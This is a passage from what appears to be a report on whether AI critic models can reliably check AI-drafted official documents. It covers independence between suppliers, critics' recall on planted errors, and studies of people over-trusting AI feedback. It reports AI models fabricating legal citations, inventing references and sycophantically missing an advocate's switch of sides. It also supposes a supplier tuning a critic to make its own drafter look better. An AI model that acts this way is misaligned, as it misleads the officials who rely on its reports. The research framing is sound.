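| 5. Unedited critiques | Fails, because the drafter rewrites the text first | Switch off automatic rewriting |
| 6. Record | Fails, because the file holds only a count of issues | Save the critiques and settings |

The ministry could therefore fix everything except term 4 without changing supplier. It is debatable how much the remaining failure matters, but it could do harm even if everyone at the company is honest. If customers complain that the critic finds too many faults, its engineers may raise the threshold for reporting them, which would make the company's drafter look better. Term 3 guards against this only if the supplier cannot change the model or its hidden instructions without telling the ministry.

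With those changes, the arrangement would resemble what the Shuttle committee called internal IV&V, in which the checkers work for the developer's company but answer to different managers. The committee thought such checkers learn the system faster and cost less but are prone to errors of omission because they share the developers' environment and culture. A ministry might accept this arrangement for a routine circular but not for a notice that allocates tens of millions of pounds.

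The example also shows weaknesses in the specimen. Two suppliers can sell products that run on the same underlying model, which is why term 1 refers to developers. Term 4 is harder to get right because AI companies invest in one another, as Google has in Anthropic. If a ministry copied the SEC's rule on clients that invest in their auditors, it could not use Anthropic's Claude to critique documents drafted with Google's Gemini. There are few leading developers, so a strict rule might leave almost no permissible pairs. The specimen therefore bars only common ownership, and a ministry could ask suppliers to disclose smaller stakes.

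Term 3 does not make the instructions fully independent either, because an official in internal audit may still answer to the minister who wants the document published by Friday. A national audit office would be further removed from the minister, though probably slower.

### When the best critic comes from the drafter's developer

The drafter's developer may have the most capable model on the market, and it knows its own system's tendencies. An office that rejects a critic from that developer could end up with a less capable one that finds fewer faults. The bank regulators offer some support for this objection, writing that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on the organisation chart. Strict independence has drawbacks in auditing too. Hohl described a company whose chairman and audit committee member said that the rules left it with no choice of auditor.

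Which critic finds more depends on two quantities. Let *r* be the critic's recall on errors that it does not share with the drafter, and *s* the proportion of the draft's errors that it does share. The critic then finds

*r* × (1 − *s*)

of the errors. Suppose that a critic from the drafter's developer has an *r* of 90% and shares 40% of the errors, while a weaker outside critic has an *r* of 75% and shares 10%. The first finds 54% of the errors and the second 67.5%. If the first critic shared less than a quarter of the drafter's errors, it would be the better choice. These numbers are invented, and how often real models share errors is a question for measurement.

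People planted the errors in a standard benchmark, so a critic's score on it is close to *r* and gives little information about *s*. To estimate *s*, an office would need a collection of mistakes that its own drafter made and that somebody caught without the critic's help.

The office can also use both critics. Each company that developed Shuttle software had an internal checking team, and NASA hired two outside firms to check the software as well. A drafting office could likewise run the developer's critic as often as it wants while writing, as long as an independent critic reviews the version that goes to the approver. Term 1 would then apply only to the final review.

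### When the critic sees the drafter's working

A critic that sees the drafter's notes may find more than one that sees only the finished text. The notes might show, for example, that the drafter searched for evidence, found none and wrote the claim anyway. The Shuttle committee's report supports this objection to independence. The Air Force told the committee that the further its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. The committee wanted checkers to review both how the developers worked and what they produced.

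Technical independence requires the checkers to reach their own understanding of the problem without the developers' influence, but it doesn't require them to ignore the developers' material. An office can approximate this independence by running the critic twice. In the first run, the critic receives the draft, the official's brief and the original sources, and the office saves the resulting critiques. In the second run, the critic also receives the drafter's notes.

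The critic should read the sources before it reads the drafter's notes. If the notes on a grant notice claim that a review of family planning methods shows an effect on abstinence, a critic that reads them first may accept the claim, while one that has already read the review is more likely to report the contradiction. The notes may also be a poor record of how the model arrived at its text. The office should list the problems found with the notes separately from those found without them, so that it can tell after a few months whether the notes add anything. If they don't, it can drop the second run, with the notes, and give the approver a shorter list.

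### Offices that cannot run two systems

Small offices may lack the money for a second system or the staff to manage it. Large offices struggle too. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An independent critic would not solve that problem and could worsen it by giving overworked staff more to read.

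The cost of the second system is easier to deal with, because offices can share one. NASA has a single IV&V facility that serves the whole agency unless it approves another provider. If NASA cannot afford to check a qualifying project, the project must pay for the check itself or obtain a formal waiver, which at least records that nobody did the check. A government could similarly run one critic for all its small offices, with central staff writing the instructions and paying the bill, which would also help satisfy terms 3 and 4. However, every office would then inherit the same blind spots.

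An office can also reserve the independent critic for the documents that matter most. One of the outside firms on the Shuttle concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only when NASA raised a pressing issue. A small council might do the same with decisions that spend a lot of money or take away someone's licence. The committee warned that a cursory check of everything gives little assurance, so the council would do better to check a few documents thoroughly.

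Some offices already have AI tools from two suppliers. iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM* reports that Australia's Attorney-General's Department has set up Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Google's NotebookLM for staff to use with protected data. The article doesn't mention staff using one tool to check the other's output, and a national department has more resources than a council. But staff in an office with a similar setup could try an independent critic without buying anything new.

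An office with only one AI system can still look up a draft's references in a public database, which is independent of any model. For arguments that a database can't settle, the office could ask a colleague who had no part in the draft to read the passages on which the decision depends.

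## Do critics find the errors that matter, beyond false citations?

An office could follow every rule about independence and still have a critic that finds only small faults. Even a perfect citation checker would not have resolved Judge Cooper's other objections to the HHS notices, including the unexplained abstinence requirement.

### Five faults in one draft

Suppose a county council asks an AI to draft a paper that recommends replacing three rural bus routes with minibuses that passengers book by phone. Every source cited in the draft exists, but the draft has five other faults. To score a critic on these faults, a researcher needs an answer key, a list of the real faults that does not depend on the critic.

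| Fault | Example in the draft | What a correct critique has to show | Can an answer key exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The subsidy is £14 per passenger | The accounts give £11.40 | Yes, from the accounts |
| Internal contradiction | The summary promises savings of £400,000 and the annex £310,000 | The two passages side by side | Yes, from the draft itself |
| Claim the evidence does not bear | A trial in a city proves that minibuses will suit villages | What the trial measured, and why villages differ | Mostly, if experts who read the trial agree |
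| Missing option or group | Nothing about running the buses less often, or about pupils who catch the 7.40 | That the option is realistic or the group affected, and that no page mentions it | Only for items that a law, checklist or consultation has named |
| Weak argument | Falling passenger numbers prove low demand, although the council had cut the evening buses first | A flaw that would change a competent reader's mind | Seldom, because experts may grade it differently |

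The faults that are easiest to score are not the ones most likely to change the decision. A subsidy of £11.40 would weaken the case for minibuses but might not defeat it, whereas the recommendation may be wrong altogether if passengers left because the evening buses stopped running. Yet most measurements of critics cover faults that have a clear answer key.

### Errors planted in research papers

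Researchers have tested critics on research papers more than on any other kind of long expert document. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 clean papers. Some are surface errors, such as a flipped sign, which a reader can catch within a single equation. Others affect definitions, proofs, arguments or accounts of experiments. The most expensive models reviewed only 24 of the papers, three from each field.

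In November, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reported a similar test with 100 planted errors, 7 of which no system found. It calls its results very similar to those of Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, which planted errors in papers from eight fields and found 71.6% of them with its best configuration. Judging by the eight fields, the Chicago study appears to be *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*.

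A good critic in 2026 therefore finds about seven in ten planted errors in a research paper. Together, all the systems in the November test found 93 of 100, but to get that result an approver would have to read every system's list, including its false alarms.

The answer key is itself uncertain. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* checked 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors, and 5 ambiguous. If that sample is typical and the 71.6% comes from the same study, recall on the valid errors could be anywhere from about 66%, if the critic found all the doubtful errors, to about 87%, if it found none of them.

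Planted errors may also occur in different proportions from real ones, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges. For example, a critic that finds 90% of altered figures but only 40% of unsupported claims would have a recall of 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. Its recall would be 50% in an office where four out of five errors are unsupported claims and the rest are altered figures.

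The paper suggests running the best system on ordinary papers, counting the errors it reports of each type, and scaling up each count to correct for the errors it misses. The right multiplier is the inverse of recall, so if a critic finds half of the unsupported claims, each one it reports counts as two. The paper instead proposes the inverse of the miss rate, which would give the most weight to the errors the critic misses least often. No multiplier can correct the count for a type of error that the critic never reports.

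*FLAWS* (2025) comes closer to testing for the errors that matter, because each of its 713 paper-error pairs contains an error that invalidates one of the paper's key claims. However, language models inserted these errors, which may make them easier for models to recognise. Newer models have since replaced the five 2025 systems it tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

#### Counting the false alarms

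Planting errors in a document makes recall easier to measure than precision. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* concludes that precision is still not measurable, and adds that AI models report illogical or fake errors that a person has to challenge.

*To Err Is Human* (2025), an audit of published AI papers, measured precision and recall separately. For precision, the researchers sampled 60 papers in which their checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, and judged each flag themselves. For recall, they planted 90 errors in 15 papers. They sorted the mistakes into formulas, text, tables or figures, and cross-references. No category is for weak arguments or missing options, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a checker can find the errors in the last two rows of the bus table.

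One way to measure a critic's precision is to count a flag as correct only if it matches a known error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) did this with 91 annotated errors in 83 papers. A critic that makes five comments on each paper makes 415 in all, and at most 91 can match, so its precision cannot exceed 22% even if every comment is true. The paper argues from case studies that models are very unlikely to find genuine errors outside the list. *To Err Is Human* started from a different premise and looked for undiscovered mistakes in papers that had already passed review. An office should ask how any precision figure was calculated, because a low one may reflect a short list of known errors as well as false flags.

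### What people and models notice

Researchers can compare the kinds of fault that human and AI reviewers raise even without a list of the errors in a document. *Beyond Human-Likeness* compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to a 2025 machine-learning conference. Human reviewers more often criticised a paper's framing and contribution, and asked questions that suggested how to improve it. The models' reviews contained more explanation, more links between parts of a paper and more explicitly structured arguments.

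The researchers then wrote a second prompt that told the model to focus on what experts care about, such as whether the problem is important and whether the evidence fits the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, this narrowed some of the differences but mainly strengthened the models' own tendencies. Better instructions may therefore not be enough to get an AI critic to check whether the council is solving the right problem. The researchers classified the comments but didn't test whether they were correct, so the study is not evidence that either kind of reviewer is more reliable.

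### The Polish exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must draft a judgment from a set of facts in two hours. The pass mark is 50 out of 100. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes how three AI models took the 2025 exam after the human candidates had finished. The official committee marked the models' judgments.

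The researchers then gave another model, GPT-4o, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same judgments. The table shows the total marks and the marks for the use of legal provisions (up to 30 points).

| Author of the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Provisions, committee | Provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
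| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o scored all three well above the pass mark, with little difference between them. Its scores for language were close to the committee's. For analysis of the facts, also worth 30 points, it gave 25 to 27, while the committee gave 4 to 8.

The committee gave the kind of critiques an approver would want. It noted that Claude had cited articles of law that do not exist, that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem the case did not raise, and that Bielik, a smaller Polish model, had dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. A reader could have noticed Bielik's error without legal training. Karp and colleagues found GPT-4o's feedback superficial compared with the committee's.

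An approver could easily have made the same mistake as GPT-4o. Karp and colleagues report that the committee members themselves at first thought the judgments were legally sound, and changed their minds on closer reading. One said that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

Models did much better on the formal parts of the same work. Karp and colleagues had them extract details such as the date of an appeal, the fee paid and the number of days allowed from 101 real cases. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.1% accuracy across nine such items, and ordinary code then calculated the deadline. A critic built this way could reliably warn an official that an appeal had arrived late, even if it couldn't give useful feedback on the merits.

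The exam was a small test, with one case, three judgments and a judge model from 2024. GPT-4o also had to award marks, and a model told to list specific faults might have found more of them. But differences of 51 to 77 points are too large to be ordinary disagreement among examiners, and lack of information cannot explain them, since GPT-4o was given the correct analysis. The result is at least a reason not to ask a critic whether a draft is good enough to sign.

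The study also contradicts itself. It criticises Claude's judgment for using a panel of one member where the case required three, and GPT-4.1's for using a panel of several where the case required one. Both judgments concern the same case, so one of these criticisms must be wrong. A critic would only need to quote the two passages together, since only someone with the case file could say which to correct.

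### Concessions and dropped arguments

Some faults involve no contradiction or false statement. In 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI systems to law firms, tested briefs written by AI models, using court opinions from CourtListener and federal case records. According to Hicks's summary of the results, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up. Some dropped strong arguments that earlier filings had made, and some relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

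A citator can catch decisions that courts have set aside, but the other two faults look like ordinary legal writing. Suppose residents sue over the bus routes, and the council's AI-drafted reply includes the sentence "The council accepts that it did not consult residents before March." That may be true, but it could still lose the council the case if the law required consultation only before the final decision in May. No record contradicts the sentence, so a critic could object to it only if it knew what the council needed to prove.

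A dropped argument is easier to detect, because a critic that has the earlier filings can list what is missing from the new one. But lawyers deliberately drop weak arguments so that the strong ones stand out, and the critic may be unable to tell whether an omission was deliberate. A question such as "The March filing argued that the old buses will fail the 2028 emissions rules. Did you mean to leave this out?" would be better than an error report.

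Harvey tested the models as writers, and no published test appears to have measured whether a critic catches needless concessions or dropped arguments in briefs like these. The nearest evidence comes from *Facts & Fictions* (2026), in which Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues tested AI systems that play a judge so that lawyers can practise for a hearing. They gave each system the facts of a US Supreme Court case and the argument so far, and asked it what a particular justice would say next.

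Most of the models detected over 80% of logical fallacies in seven of the ten categories tested. They also touched on more than 60% of the legal issues that the real justices had raised. But when an advocate switched to the opponent's side halfway through, the models detected the switch less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, which training on human preferences encourages.

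A critic that reads a finished brief has a different task from a simulated judge in conversation, and a direct instruction to look for abandoned positions might raise the detection rate considerably. Still, the contrast suggests that a critic's skill at spotting a bad inference within an argument does not predict whether it will detect that the argument has shifted to the opposing position.

### Omissions

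To find an omission, a critic has to compare the draft with something outside it, because the draft contains no passage to point to. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* mentions AbsenceBench, a test that gives models both an original document and a shortened version and checks whether they can tell which parts somebody deliberately removed. An approver has no complete original to compare with the draft, but an office can often supply part of one.

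For a grant notice, the agency could give the critic the previous year's notice and the list of matters the law requires the agency to consider. With the earlier HHS notice, a critic could have listed each requirement that had changed. For the bus paper, the council could supply the responses to its consultation. If the school had responded, a critic could discover that the draft never mentions the pupils.

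If no document mentions the pupils, the critic has to work out that the 7.40 bus arrives just before school starts and that the booked minibuses would probably have too few seats. A model might do this, as might a councillor who lives in the village. Researchers can plant such an omission by deleting a paragraph from a complete paper, but they can't list every option and group that a real paper should have covered. Measured recall for omissions therefore depends on how long a list someone could write in advance.

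Claims that something is missing are also a common form of false alarm. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) describes AI reviews that are long, well organised and wrong about the paper, such as one that criticises a method for not covering a case that has its own section in the appendix. An approver can check a disputed figure by looking at one page, but she may have to search the whole draft, including the annexes, to check that it never mentions school pupils. A critic can reduce this work by reporting where it looked, which words it searched for and which page came closest to mentioning the missing item.

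### Are critics improving fast enough?

Supporters of critics can fairly object that much of this evidence is old. The judge in the Polish exam was a 2024 model, and the models in *FLAWS* have newer versions. Legal AI is also changing quickly. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, the company's account of its own product, reports that the share of research answers passing every check on one benchmark rose from about 46% to 53.8% in less than two months.

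The same announcement reports Astra for Law's results on 120 legal assignments introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). An answer receives full credit only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for the assignment. Astra for Law received full credit on 25 assignments (20.8%) and fell short on the other 95. It made 0.03 materially unsupported claims per assignment, or about four in total, so at least 90 of the 95 failures must have had some other cause, such as a missing point or poor analysis. A checker that looked only for fabrications would not have caught those failures.

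An answer can fall short of full credit without being bad. Harvey's original version of the benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 criteria, or about 62 per task. A model that met each criterion 97.5% of the time, independently of the others, would miss one or two per task on average and meet all 62 on about 21% of tasks. The newest scores are similar. On 19 November, the best model in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another version of the test, passed 27.08% of tasks.

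These tests measure drafting. A model that drafts better may also criticise better, but the tests do not show that. Better drafting also makes the critic's task harder, because the critic has to find one or two missing points in a long, mostly competent document. The planted-error tests of 2026 put critics' performance at about 70%, but they do not show how it has changed over time. To find out, someone would have to run old and new critics on the same fresh papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* points out that publishing a benchmark spoils it, though repeating the test with ten new papers would not be difficult.

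### What would settle the question

The most useful test would use uncorrected drafts from an office's own AI system. Experts would list the faults without seeing the critic's output. A second group would then judge the experts' and the critic's critiques without knowing who wrote each one. Experts can judge critiques with reasonable consistency. When Duan and Li had two experts rate each of 90 AI-written reviews of papers on a five-point scale, 96.7% of the pairs of ratings were within one point of each other.

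Suppose the experts find 30 real faults, the critic finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The critic has found 12 of the experts' 30, so its recall is about 40%. If the two searches were independent, the drafts would contain about

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

faults. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. In practice, the searches will not be independent. Both sides will spot the obvious faults and both will tend to overlook the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher than 60 and the critic's recall lower than 40%. The researchers should report the result for each of the five kinds of fault separately, since a critic could reach 40% on wrong figures and contradictions alone.

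Court rulings and audits can help test whether critics find weak arguments and omissions. Researchers could give a critic the signed version of a document that a court later rejected, and check whether it identifies the court's reason. They would also need to include documents that survived a challenge, to count false alarms. Courts consider only the faults that somebody raises, so the test would miss some errors, but every fault it covered would be one that mattered. The rulings would have to be more recent than the critic's training data, because a model that had read a judgment could repeat it. Unpublished internal audits could be of any age, since the model would not have been trained on them.

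## Do people judge the critique or simply accept it?

If a critic finds most of the faults in the bus paper but also reports a few that do not exist, the approver has to tell the real faults from the false ones. To measure how well she does this, researchers have to count the correct flags she accepts, the false flags she accepts, and the errors she misses because no flag pointed to them. An official who accepts every flag has the same acceptance rate for correct and false flags, so the difference between those two rates is the best sign that she is judging at all. The number of errors she misses has to be compared with the number missed by someone who read the same draft without a critic.

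### Officials and caseworkers

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Neither the general participants nor the civil servants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

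Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for "selective adherence", in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more cautious because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm with discriminatory results to handle childcare benefits.

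The finding on automation bias is less reassuring than it looks, because the study measures only how much more people trust an algorithm than a human expert. An official who followed both uncritically would show no automation bias. If an approver accepts a false critique, it harms the document even if she would have believed the same mistake from a colleague.

Dutch police officers were selective about which AI recommendations they accepted. In *'Just like I thought'*, they used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to send patrols or similar resources. Researchers varied whether the recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and whether they came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and the explanations had no effect on their trust. An approver who behaved the same way would accept a false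 critique of a paragraph she already disliked and reject a correct critique of a policy she had championed. She would still be using her own judgement, but the critiques would seldom change her mind.

Training may help people judge a critique rather than simply accept it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

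The most detailed figures come from caseworkers who help the public apply for benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 saw only the questions and answered 49% correctly. The other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, and the researchers fixed in advance how many would be wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

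Suggestions raised accuracy to about 70% on average. Caseworkers scored 76% with the best chatbots, which were wrong at most twice, and 57% with the worst. They accepted wrong suggestions even on easy questions. On the questions that were easiest for the control group, which had no chatbot, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. Caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions on hard questions. On the hardest ones, the control group scored 22% and caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right scored 65%, though they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion.

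Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers could not check a suggestion against the rules, whereas an approver usually can. The experiment is therefore closer to a critique of something the approver cannot check, such as the size of a clinical trial, than to a critique of a doubtful footnote, which the approver can look up.

### False critiques of a person's own draft

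A list of critiques on a draft differs from an answer to a question, and Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested something much closer to it. Students in a data science course each wrote a short proposal for a piece of research, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The researchers had designed the other four to be wrong, and each had a different flaw:

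- a theory that was invented or misapplied, with fictitious references;
- a source of data that had nothing to do with the project;
- an illogical reading of the possible results;
- a structure that did not suit a proposal.

One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Difference |
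|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Accept or reject, with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Students who did not write reasons had little ability to tell good advice from bad, even though an on-screen note warned them that AI content can include mistakes. About 31% of them accepted all eight suggestions, and half of those who did took less than 54 seconds, or under seven seconds per suggestion. In the group that wrote reasons, 16% accepted everything, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

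Suppose a critic gives an office 20 critiques, of which 14 are correct and 6 are false. At the first group's rates, the approver would accept about 11 correct critiques and 4 false ones. An approver who wrote reasons would accept 12 correct critiques and between 2 and 3 false ones, but would take longer. Among the students who did not accept everything, the median time for eight suggestions rose from about two minutes to five.

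The students' reasons were often superficial. One accepted the fabricated theory with the comment "extra evidence always nice", and others repeated the claim in the suggestion that it would improve flow or readability. Most students who rejected the illogical interpretation of results had spotted the faulty logic, but those who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure often wrote only that the change was unnecessary. An office that required reasons would therefore get better decisions, but not necessarily a useful record of why officials made them.

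The participants were students with little at stake, and half of the suggestions they received were deliberately bad, a higher proportion than most offices would tolerate. They had also written the drafts themselves. An approver knows an AI-written draft less well, so she might be worse than the students at judging critiques that depend on the draft's purpose, but better at judging critiques about rules she has applied for years.

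### Reviewers who could ignore the critic

A much larger trial found people far less compliant. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, tried an AI critic on the reviewers of its 2025 papers. The system commented on passages in their reviews that were vague, unprofessional or based on a misunderstanding of the paper, but it did not propose new criticisms. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 received comments about an hour after submission. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments.

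Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, who could also edit but got no feedback. The system made 69,836 comments, and reviewers adopted about 18% of them. Those who revised adopted roughly two thirds of the comments they received, and the rate was higher when the system made fewer comments. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, but the pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their comments.

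Some reviewers clearly checked the comment before acting on it. One had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of models from Meta. The system replied that the paper already had results for one Llama model, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about a newer one on a particular dataset.

The trial is strong evidence that people will ignore an AI critic when they are free to, but it doesn't show whether they ignored the right comments. Thakkar and colleagues did not record which comments were wrong, so the 82% that reviewers ignored may include both bad advice and good advice that tired volunteers did not want to act on. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise than those who submitted near the deadline, which suggests that lack of time was one reason reviewers ignored comments.

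Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the same conference for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026). The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their authority to judge the paper. Officials who reacted the same way would improve a notice's wording but leave its weakest argument unchanged. However, an official whose file records every dismissed critique has more reason to comply than a conference reviewer, who answers to nobody for ignoring a comment.

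### Errors that no flag points to

None of these experiments measured what people miss when the critic reports nothing. The students saw no list of errors that GPT-4.1 had overlooked, and the caseworkers always received a suggestion. CriticGPT's contractors started from its comments and rarely added their own, which is one warning sign, but there was no separate count of the errors it had missed.

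Approvers who cannot judge a passage should say so and send it to a specialist, but less direct evidence suggests that AI advice may discourage this. In an experiment with about 850 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared answers with and without AI advice on the screen. The advice lowered the rate at which people suspended judgement by 33 percentage points. It also lowered their accuracy by 20 points without stakes and by about 13 points with them. Adding stakes did not significantly change the advice's effect on suspended judgement.

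The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, which appears to cover the same research, reports that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The advice in question was wrong, so these figures don't estimate the effect of an average critic. They matter for critics mainly because a report with no flags is also a kind of advice. If officials treat "no problems found" as an answer, some passages they would have referred to a specialist will go out unexamined.

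### Evidence without a verdict

Researchers once hoped that explanations would lead people to trust AI systems the right amount. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises later work that helps to account for this result. An explanation prevents blind acceptance only if it makes checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. A quotation from the source makes checking easier because the reader can compare it with the draft, while fluent reasoning gives her more to take on trust.

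Jain and colleagues separated these ingredients in their fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited online judged whether single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini model were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, reached a verdict and estimated its confidence. The researchers split the raters into ten groups. Nine saw different parts of this output or a pair of opposing versions, and one worked without it.

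The comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right about only 60% of them, compared with 69% for raters working alone. The table gives accuracy separately for sentences the assistant judged correctly and sentences it judged incorrectly.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
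| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict together, with or without the confidence score, gained the most accuracy when the assistant was right and lost the most when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the quotations gained 8 points when the assistant was right and had no measurable loss when it was wrong. They were the only assisted group whose overall accuracy rose significantly, to 73.3%. Raters relied too much on the assistant's summary when they saw a verdict together with the reasoning or the confidence score, despite warnings in several places that it could mislead.

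A critic can follow the successful version by showing the claim beside the source passage, as in the support checks above, and giving its opinion afterward, if at all. Jain and colleagues' assistant quoted the web pages word for word. An office would need a guarantee that its critic does the same, because GPT-5 sometimes invented wording in Verma's citation test.

A strict rule about quotations can also make an assistant miss real problems. The ICLR system seldom told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because its designers required a direct quotation as proof. It therefore raised fewer false alarms of this type but probably missed many real misunderstandings. When the problem is an omission, the draft has no passage to quote.

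Evidence does not protect people from every mistake the assistant makes. The system that reached the wrong verdict also selected the quotations, and Jain and colleagues did not measure whether particular quotations were misleading. The raters judged one sentence at a time, so the experiment cannot show when an official comparing 40 pairs of passages might start to skim.

### Deciding before reading the critique

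In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people think before relying on the AI by having them decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. The written reasons in Tao and colleagues' experiment apply the same principle at the point when people accept the advice.

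*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave participants five AI-written projects, three with errors and two without, and separately counted how often people accepted a faulty project and how often they rejected a sound one. Not all the designs for making people think first differed significantly from one another in how many faulty projects people accepted, so the advice to "make people think first" is too general.

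Forming an opinion first can protect an official from a persuasive false critique. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students answered questions and then discussed them with an AI assistant. The more confident they had been in their answer, the less often the assistant changed their minds when they disagreed. But the police officers' behaviour suggests that confidence also makes people hold on to wrong opinions. An official who has already written that a section is sound may resist a correct critique of it.

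The official with the 90-page notice did not have the three hours she would need to read the whole draft before opening the list of critiques. She could instead spend half an hour on the two or three passages that the decision depends on, write down her doubts, and then open the list. She would already have her own view of those passages when she read the critiques, and her notes would also show whether the critic had missed something she had seen. For references and arithmetic, where her first opinion is worth little, she could go straight to the critiques.

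### How sure the critic is

A critic could attach a confidence score to each critique, such as "85% sure", but Jain and colleagues found that this can backfire. Their assistant's scores were fairly accurate, since it was right more often when it reported higher confidence. Yet on the sentences it got wrong, raters who saw only its verdict and score did significantly worse than unaided raters. The researchers' review of earlier work suggests that expressing doubt in words may help more than using numbers.

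The same scores were useful for dividing the work between the assistant and people. The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. When it decided the sentences it was sure about and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people had its quotations. An office could use confidence scores to order the list of critiques, so that the official investigates the doubtful ones while she is fresh. But it could not let the critic settle the confident ones alone, because the official answers for the whole document.

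In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did better where people were stronger than the AI to begin with. Jain and colleagues' 91.3% is one of the exceptions, but their method depends on reliable confidence scores.

People often do not judge the critique. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried to repeat an earlier success on 1,886 questions covering expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9%, for the AI alone, to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

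Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was too small to rule out chance. They did better with wrong advice than the caseworkers did, and seeing an alternative may have helped. But the questions were so hard that most people would have been wrong anyway, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much.

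### What the critic did not check

The general warnings in these experiments had little effect. Students saw a note about AI mistakes and still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, and several groups of Jain and colleagues' raters relied too much on the assistant despite repeated warnings. A general warning gives readers no reason to check any particular page more closely.

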